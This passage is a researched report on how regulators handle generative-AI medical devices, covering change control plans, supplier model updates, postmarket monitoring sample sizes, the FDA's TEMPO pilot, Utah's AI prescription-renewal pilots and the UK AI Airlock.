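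A foundation model supplied by another company can change without ever learning from the device's patients, because the supplier may freeze each version and then replace it with another. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA's discussion paper distinguishes between changes the device maker starts, ongoing evolution of the model, and updates by the foundation model's developer.

### What a change control plan contains

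A maker generally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can record smaller changes in its own quality system. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for significant changes in advance, as UpDoc's maker did. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts, which the FDA's August 2025 version keeps:

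- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. It also states how often changes will happen, whether software or a person will apply them, and whether every customer will get the same version.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the maker sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
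- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

The FDA recommends that the plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. These changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a new version misses a pass mark, the maker must record the failure and not release the version, unless it can trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Departing from the plan would generally make the device illegal to sell.

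One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. The maker can release a retrained version that meets both conditions without a new submission. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new submission to claim this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

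Plans can also cover changes that software applies automatically. The FDA is willing to consider these changes, so an unlocked model is not ruled out in principle. The agency suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go.

### Detecting a change

If the triage assistant's supplier announces that it will retire the current model in 60 days and offer a newer one, the company knows that it has to retest. But a supplier might also adjust a model without telling anyone. Lenz points out that the quality-system rules require verification after release when the design changes, but a generative device's performance can drift without any discrete change.

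The company therefore has to look for changes itself. In October 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unexpected change to a cloud supplier's model. Suppose the company reran 1,000 difficult emergency cases each night, and the authorized version usually got about five wrong. An alarm set at 12 errors would go off by chance no more than about twice a year. If an unannounced change tripled the errors to 15 a night, the alarm would have at least an 80% chance of going off on the first night.

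Running the same test cases every night is a good way to detect a change in the system, because a harder or easier mix of cases can't explain a shift in the score. It doesn't give a good estimate of the error rate on new cases. A shift in the score also doesn't show which component changed or whether patients are worse off, and the test can miss a fault in a kind of emergency that it doesn't include.

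### A better average with more missed emergencies

The company next runs its full set of tests on the new model, inside the finished product. Hall Render report that under the FDA's approach, the assessment made before authorization could serve as the baseline for judging later versions. The results might look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Element | Cases | Old model correct | New model correct | Lowest acceptable score |
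|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing difficult emergencies | 500 | 490 (98%) | 475 (95%) | 97% |
| Staying in scope | 500 | 480 (96%) | 485 (97%) | 95% |
| Gathering information | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 910 (91%) | 83% |
| Communicating clearly | 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 930 (93%) | 86% |
| All cases | 3,000 | 2,700 (90%) | 2,800 (93%) | |

The new model is better on average and on three of the four elements, but it misses 25 emergencies instead of 10. This could happen if the supplier had trained it to alarm people less, which most users with sore throats would prefer. The new model fails when each element has its own limit, but a company that had set only an overall limit of 90% would release it.

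Because both versions answered the same cases, the company can also count the cases where the result changed. Suppose the new model corrects five of the old model's ten misses but misses 20 cases that the old model caught. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5, in either direction, would happen only about once in 250 comparisons. The company should have clinicians read all 20 new misses, which may share a symptom or a style of writing.

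The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Without the comparison with the original, small losses could add up, as they can in a chain of non-inferiority trials. If each update could lose up to one percentage point against the previous version, four updates that each lowered emergency recognition by 0.9 points would all pass, although recognition would have fallen from 98% to 94.4%. The second update would fail the same limit when compared with the original, because the total loss would be 1.8 points.

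A company can rerun 3,000 written emergencies overnight, but a study of how nurses catch errors or how patients follow advice takes longer to repeat. If the new model asks different questions or sounds more confident, the earlier study's results may no longer apply. In its list of questions for makers, the FDA asks whether testing on a database is enough or whether people need to use the changed device. Changing the triage assistant's model should normally require repeating the usability study, at least on a smaller scale.

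### Release, roll back or file

What the company may do next depends on the results and on its plan:

| Situation | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The plan covers the change, and the new version meets every limit | Releases it, records the results, updates the labelling and tells users |
| The new version misses a limit | Keeps the old version, or returns to it if the change is already live |
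| The plan doesn't cover the change, and the change could significantly affect safety | Files a new submission and waits for authorization |

The company can roll back only while the supplier still offers the old version. If the supplier retires it after 60 days and testing takes 20, the company has 40 days left to get a new submission cleared. The FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc. At that speed, the assistant would have no permitted model for 45 days, and the company would have to suspend the service. The company should decide beforehand what users will see during the suspension, such as the number of a nurse advice line.

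### Why a supplier's new model fits the plan badly

Change control plans suit a maker that retrains its own model. The FDA's guidance divides the modification protocol into four components, and a company that rents its model can complete only some of them:

| Component | The maker retrains its own model | The supplier replaces the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | The maker chooses the new data and keeps test cases separate | The maker may not know what the training data contains, or whether it includes the test cases |
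| Retraining | The maker describes what will change and why | The supplier decides, possibly after the FDA has authorized the plan |
| Performance evaluation | The maker runs the agreed tests | The maker can run the same tests |
| Update procedures | The maker chooses the date and can keep the old version | The supplier may set the date and remove the old version |

A company could try to base its change control plan entirely on performance evaluation, accepting any successor model that passed the agreed tests, whatever the supplier had done to it. At the FDA's November 2024 meeting, the head of Innolitics described change control plans as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". The FDA's guidance offers some support for this approach, since it allows that more comprehensive testing could justify a broader set of changes.

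The objection is that a new model may fail in ways the old tests don't cover, because the company wrote those tests for the old model's known weaknesses. The new model may also have new abilities, as the patient monitor did when it learned to predict. For instance, a model that can read photographs might comment on a rash that a user uploads, which the triage assistant is not allowed to do.

According to Arnold & Porter, the approaches the FDA is considering for changes range from records in the maker's quality system to authorization before release. A plan could reasonably cover minor updates to the same model if the company adds new test cases each time. Replacing the model with one from a new generation or another supplier should require a new submission if the device advises on emergencies. For a device that explains slightly low vitamin D, a plan based on tests alone would probably be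 enough.

### The proposed master file

Part of the problem is that the device maker and the FDA may both know little about the foundation model. The discussion paper proposes a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's developer would send confidential information directly to the FDA. With the developer's permission, a device maker could cite the file in its submission without seeing the contents. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to the gel capsule around a drug. The capsule's manufacturer may want to keep its ingredients secret from the drug company, but the FDA needs to know them to assess the drug.

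According to Hall Render, a file could describe the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, its supported uses and its known failures. It could also report results on health benchmarks and in different patient groups, describe the model's safety guardrails, record whether audit logs are available, and list the developer's commitments about updates. Ten device makers that use the same model could then cite one file instead of each trying to obtain the information.

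A file from the model's developer would help most with the first review, when a reviewer could learn from it, for example, that the developer had trained the model on a public benchmark the device maker was relying on. It would help less with later changes unless the developer kept it current and promised to give notice of updates. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use.

Developers may have little reason to submit a voluntary file. The FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose", according to Innolitics, and asks what would make such a file useful. Developers of general-purpose models sell mostly to customers who don't need FDA authorization, so the extra medical sales may not justify the work. Filing would also mean sharing valuable secrets about training data and architecture, even if the FDA keeps them confidential. Promising to announce every update could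 slow releases for all of a developer's customers.

Competition could change this. Innolitics thinks a developer could attract device makers by making their reviews easier. If one major developer filed, its rivals might have to follow to keep their medical customers, but a regulator can't count on that.

### What contracts and version pinning can do

A device maker can get some of the same protection by contract. Covington notes that the FDA asks about both contractual and technical controls for supplier updates. The most useful technical control is version pinning, in which the supplier keeps serving one named version to a customer while other customers move to a newer one. The contract should state how long that version will stay available.

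For the triage assistant, 20 days of testing, an 85-day review and two weeks to release the update add up to about four months. The company would therefore need at least four months' notice from the model's supplier, early access to the new model, and a period when both versions are running. A new usability study would take longer. Hall Render also advises companies to review their audit rights, incident response and contingency plans. A regulator should ask to see these terms before authorizing a device that depends on a supplier's model, because the company can't keep a promise to roll back if the supplier deletes the old version.

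Pinning has limits. A small device company may lack the bargaining power to get six months' notice from a large supplier. A pinned model also keeps its faults, and the supplier may insist on an urgent security fix. Nor does the same version name guarantee the same behavior. Suzuki found that verdicts differed between days under the same listed version, so the nightly test is still necessary.

The company has the most control when it runs its own copy of a model whose weights it can download and keep. No supplier can then retire or alter the model, though the company may have to accept a less capable one and run it securely itself. It would also have to retest the model after replacing its servers, because a different chip can change some of the answers.

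## Allowing use before all the evidence is in

Even a company that controls its own model cannot learn everything about a device before selling it, because some harms are too rare or develop too slowly for a trial to detect. In its discussion paper, the FDA therefore asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative device before marketing in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Covington reads this as a sign that the FDA may be open to doing some of its checks after launch.

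The idea predates language models. Lenz points out that FDA guidance already allows data collected after launch to settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but adds that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice.

### What patients and companies would gain or lose

The best argument for allowing use before all the evidence is in is that a premarket study measures a device at one moment, while users' questions, medical advice and the supplier's model all keep changing. Ordinary use also produces far more cases than any test. If the hypothetical triage assistant handled 100,000 conversations a month, 5,000 of them emergencies, it would handle 3,000 emergencies in 18 days, as many as in its whole premarket test.

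Delaying authorization can also harm patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. If an assistant prevented 50 dangerous decisions a month, a two-year delay would allow 1,200 of them. But the missing evidence is needed to show whether the assistant has that benefit, and the delay would prevent 1,200 dangerous decisions if the assistant instead caused them at the same rate.

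Patients bear most of the risk if the company is wrong, while the company earns revenue from the start. In a conventional trial, participants agree to that risk and an ethics board reviews it beforehand. Someone who downloads an app may not realize that the company is still gathering the evidence.

Many harms also go unreported. If a man follows a chatbot's advice to stay at home and dies of a heart attack, his family may never learn that he asked it. Even when a company finds a problem, withdrawing the product can be difficult, because a clinic may have already cut the nurses who used to do the work.

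The FDA may also lack the power to make companies monitor their devices in return for early authorization. Lenz thinks the paper's monitoring proposals may need new legal authority, whereas its premarket proposals seem to fit existing processes. In *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, an article from the consultancy Innolitics, Giese (2026) reports that the FDA has made monitoring a special control in a few recent De Novo decisions, but finds it unclear how the agency will enforce it. Enforcement matters because a company already selling its device has little to gain from looking hard for its own errors.

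### What the commenters wanted

The American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Under that principle, a regulator could accept more uncertainty about a device that explains vitamin D results than about one that advises on chest pain. In October 2026, the telehealth group ATA Action asked for manufacturer accountability, wider use of change control plans, and sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) run jointly by federal and state authorities (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

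Commenters disagreed more clearly when the FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices of all kinds. According to MedTech Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting after launch and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do that reporting, while device companies asked the FDA to rely on its existing rules. The American Hospital Association came closest to proposing the trade, suggesting, according to 24x7, that detailed monitoring plans, with extra controls where appropriate, could streamline clearance.

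A regulator should not give device companies both the lighter review that the hospitals describe and the freedom from new monitoring duties that the companies requested, because the combination would lower the standard of evidence. This could happen by default. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

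### Four ways to watch a product in use

Lenz lists three methods from the discussion paper: repeated benchmarking, clinician review of sampled outputs, and monitoring for declining performance. Repeating a benchmark can reveal that the product has changed, but it says nothing about what happened to a particular user. For that, a company has four main options:

| Method | What the company does | What it tends to miss |
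|---|---|---|
| Sampled review | Has clinicians read a random share of conversations | Danger signs that the user never mentioned |
| Drift detection | Tracks changes in what users type and what the product recommends | Errors too rare to shift the totals |
| Incident reports | Collects complaints and reports of harm | Harms that nobody connects to the product |
| Outcome linkage | Matches conversations to later hospital and death records | Harms that leave no record, and people it can't match |

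Detecting drift takes little effort because software can cover every conversation. If the share of users whom the assistant tells to manage at home rose from 60% to 62%, the change would stand out within a week. It might only mean that the cold season had started, so someone would have to investigate. But if missed emergencies doubled from 5 to 10 a month among 100,000 users, that share would change by only 0.005 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

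Incident reports would do little better in this example. If people reported one missed emergency in ten, the doubling would raise the number of reports from one every two months to one a month. The company also can't calculate an error rate from reports alone, since it doesn't know how many harms went unreported.

Outcome linkage can find cases that every other method misses. A user having a heart attack may forget to mention that he is sweating, so the assistant recommends rest, and a clinician who later reads the conversation agrees. Only a hospital record from the next morning shows that the advice was wrong. Some people would have an emergency the next day even after perfect advice, so the company should compare its users with similar people who phoned a nurse. Linkage also requires users' identities, their permission and the cooperation of hospitals, which the company behind a free chatbot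 may struggle to get.

### Why reviewers need about 8,000 outputs

Suppose severe errors occurred in 1 of every 1,000 outputs when the FDA authorized a device, and the company wants to know if the rate has doubled. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. The number of outputs that clinicians have to review is

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

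Here p₀ is the old rate, 0.001, and p₁ is the new one, 0.002. The z values are 1.645 for the one-sided 5% test and 0.842 for 80% power, which gives n ≈ 8,000. Reviewers would expect to find 8 severe errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. An alarm set at 13 errors would detect the doubling about 81% of the time and go off falsely about 6% of the time, slightly above the 5% target because the threshold must be a whole number.

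At three minutes per conversation, the review would take 400 hours of clinicians' time, which is affordable. The larger cost is the harm that accumulates while reviewers work through the sample. For a service with 100,000 conversations a month, it depends on the share they read:

| Share reviewed | Conversations until reviewers have read 8,000 | Time taken | Extra severe errors meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
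| All | 8,000 | 2 to 3 days | 8 |
| 10% | 80,000 | 24 days | 80 |
| 1% | 800,000 | 8 months | 800 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the company knows the old rate exactly and that reviewers recognize every severe error. If the company also has to estimate the old rate from a sample, it needs about 18,500 outputs from each period. If reviewers recognize only half of the severe errors, the 8,000 becomes 16,000.

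For the triage assistant, the 8,000 outputs would all have to come from emergencies, and finding that many would take a random sample of about 160,000 conversations. The company can reduce the sample by reviewing more of the conversations where a missed emergency is most likely, such as those where someone mentioned chest pain and the assistant recommended staying at home. It still needs a smaller random sample of the rest, because a missed emergency may look harmless in the transcript.

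### The FDA's TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already trying a version of this approach in a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), which lets selected companies supply digital health devices before they are authorized. The devices go to patients covered by ACCESS, a Medicare payment model for technology-supported care of chronic conditions.

FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lets companies ask the agency not to enforce its requirement for premarket authorization or its rules on informed consent and ethics boards. In return, companies collect data from actual use and should eventually apply for authorization. A clinician must supervise the treatment, and the device must not present a potential for serious risk to patients. Eligible conditions include high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain, depression and anxiety. The FDA expects to choose up to about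 ten companies in each of four clinical areas.

Four had joined by August 21, 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*:

| Company | Product |
|---|---|
| Dexcom | Combines glucose readings with AI-generated insights for people with or at risk of type 2 diabetes |
| Cadence | Helps clinicians start and adjust blood-pressure drugs |
| Limbic | Provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent |
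| SonderMind | Offers an app for depression or anxiety alongside therapy or medication |

Becker's identifies the Cadence and Limbic products as generative. Their participation in the TEMPO pilot is not authorization, so it is consistent with the health department's statement in September that the FDA had authorized no generative-AI devices. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) makes clear that the agency has not evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot.

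Cadence keeps its software within a protocol, with deterministic safety checks, and excludes patients with heart failure and several other conditions. It announced these limits when it joined (Cadence, 2026). Blood pressure is also easy to measure repeatedly, so the company should notice fairly quickly if patients' readings are getting worse.

Limbic's product, Unpacked, is a harder case because the conversation is the treatment. Separate software checks what the patient says and the language model's draft replies, and clinicians review sessions and receive safety alerts. The company excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or dementia, among others. Giese describes an earlier randomized study in which 227 volunteers each had a single session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model inside Limbic's system. Clinicians who didn't know which was which rated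 therapeutic skill at 4.5 on average for Limbic's system and 3.2 for the ordinary models. They also rated Limbic's system above the human therapists. The study didn't measure whether anyone recovered.

Limbic also analysed 19,674 conversations from its existing products. A language model scored each one for therapeutic skill, and clinicians also scored 128 of the transcripts. Such scoring is a practical way to notice a general decline in quality, but it is weak evidence about rare dangerous replies. Even if none of the 128 transcripts contained one, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% of conversations.

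For a depressed patient, how often the software misses a sign of danger matters more. Limbic's detector for suicidal thoughts and risk of abuse scored an F1 of 0.69. F1 combines the share of risky messages caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so a score of 0.69 could mean the detector caught anywhere from 53% to 100% of risky messages. The advisory committee asked for the miss rate for this reason. Excluding suicidal patients at the start reduces the danger, but some patients will become suicidal during treatment.

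The pilot's outcome data may also be hard to interpret. The FDA encourages applicants to propose performance goals and a statistical plan, but its list of suggested information does not include a comparison group. Without one, falling depression scores among Limbic's patients would not prove that the calls had helped, because patients may improve anyway, as Therabot's waitlist group did.

The FDA gives six months as an example of how often companies might report adverse events and new risks. On that schedule, the first reports would arrive in early 2027. The agency could presumably end its leniency towards a company whose device was harming people, but its published questions and answers do not include the rate of harm at which it would do so.

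### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further towards letting AI act without a clinician. In January 2026, the state agreed to a 12-month pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The AI can only renew a clinician's existing prescriptions, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot renew prescriptions for controlled substances or change a patient's treatment. The state has relaxed only its own rules, so federal law still applies.

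In the first phase, a doctor has to authorize every renewal. Accounts differ on how long this phase lasts. Healthesystems says it covers the first 250 patients, but the law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, says it covers the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If the list contained 20 classes, Dinsmore's version would require 5,000 reviews. Doctors check 10% of decisions in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

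Doctronic sends the state monthly figures on renewals, denials and how often doctors agreed with the AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires it to report any harm to health of which it "becomes aware", which is a much weaker duty than contacting patients to find out. Before a renewal, the company has to tell users that they are dealing with AI and how to complain, but it does not have to disclose the AI's error rate.

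Results from the first five months appeared in May. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases.

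The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first hesitated, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If a second doctor had also checked the approvals, they would probably have objected to some. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

Doctors considered 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious, and one of the company's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Such tuning could be useful, but the 91% figure would no longer apply to the system.

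About three months into the pilot, Utah said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Outside testers had deliberately attacked the system and found vulnerabilities, but the state thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctors were still authorizing every prescription, so the lack of reported incidents was evidence about the AI and the doctors together.

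In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's suspension. They had learned of the pilot only after it began. The state defended its vetting of the company's safety plan and has since set up a working group with the board. In a separate letter, the American College of Physicians argued that a refill request can be an important chance to notice a worsening illness or a complication of the drug. A doctor who later reads only the facts the AI collected could miss that chance.

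Utah's second pilot, with Nolla Health, lets an AI issue new prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. The pilot began in October 2026. Becker's Hospital Review reported that month that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

Either Doctronic or the state can end their agreement at any time and for any reason, but officials will know to stop the pilot only if someone notices a problem. It would be better to set a trigger in advance, such as a second severe error within a certain number of reviewed renewals, so that officials don't have to decide under pressure from a company whose customers have come to depend on the service. Officials would also need a plan for those patients, because the company loses its legal protection as soon as it receives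 notice, and some patients would be about to run out of their medicine.

### The UK's AI Airlock

The UK is taking a more cautious approach. Its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, set up the AI Airlock in 2024 so that companies and officials could work out together how to test AI products that fit existing rules poorly. Taking part doesn't authorize a product for sale. The results are mainly lessons about testing methods and can't show how often a product causes harm in ordinary use, but patients face much less risk from an unproven product.

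### Could these steps detect serious harm?

The number of patients at each step largely determines which errors reviewers can find. If they recognize every severe error they see, the chance that at least one will appear is:

| Patients reviewed | If 1 in 100 has a severe error | If 1 in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first step) | 63% | 10% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first phase, on one account) | 92% | 22% |
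| 500 (Nolla's second step) | 99% | 39% |
| 3,000 | Over 99% | 95% |

Utah's steps are therefore reasonably good at finding common faults but poor at finding rare ones. This is probably acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes would cause irritation or leave the acne untreated. It is much less reassuring for the drugs on Doctronic's list, which include treatments for diabetes and high blood pressure. An AI that wrongly renewed a dangerous prescription for 1 patient in 1,000 would have a 78% chance of not making that mistake in the first 250 patients. Once doctors were checking only 10% of decisions, it would take about 80,000 renewals to detect a doubling of that rate.

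More reviews would not reveal harms that appear later. A renewal can look correct when issued but injure the patient two months later if the drug is damaging her kidneys and nobody has ordered a blood test. To find such cases, Doctronic would have to contact patients or link its renewals to laboratory and hospital records. TEMPO is better placed to find them because its companies treat patients over time and must report outcomes, but even 40 companies with good records could miss a rare harm if each had only a few hundred patients.

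Utah could improve its steps by basing them on the danger of each drug. If wrongly renewing a drug could kill a patient, doctors could continue to authorize every prescription for it until 3,000 had passed without a severe error. For drugs with milder risks, doctors could switch to checking only a sample after a few hundred. This would delay full automation for the most dangerous drugs, perhaps by years if few people take them, and the company might reasonably decide to leave those drugs to doctors.
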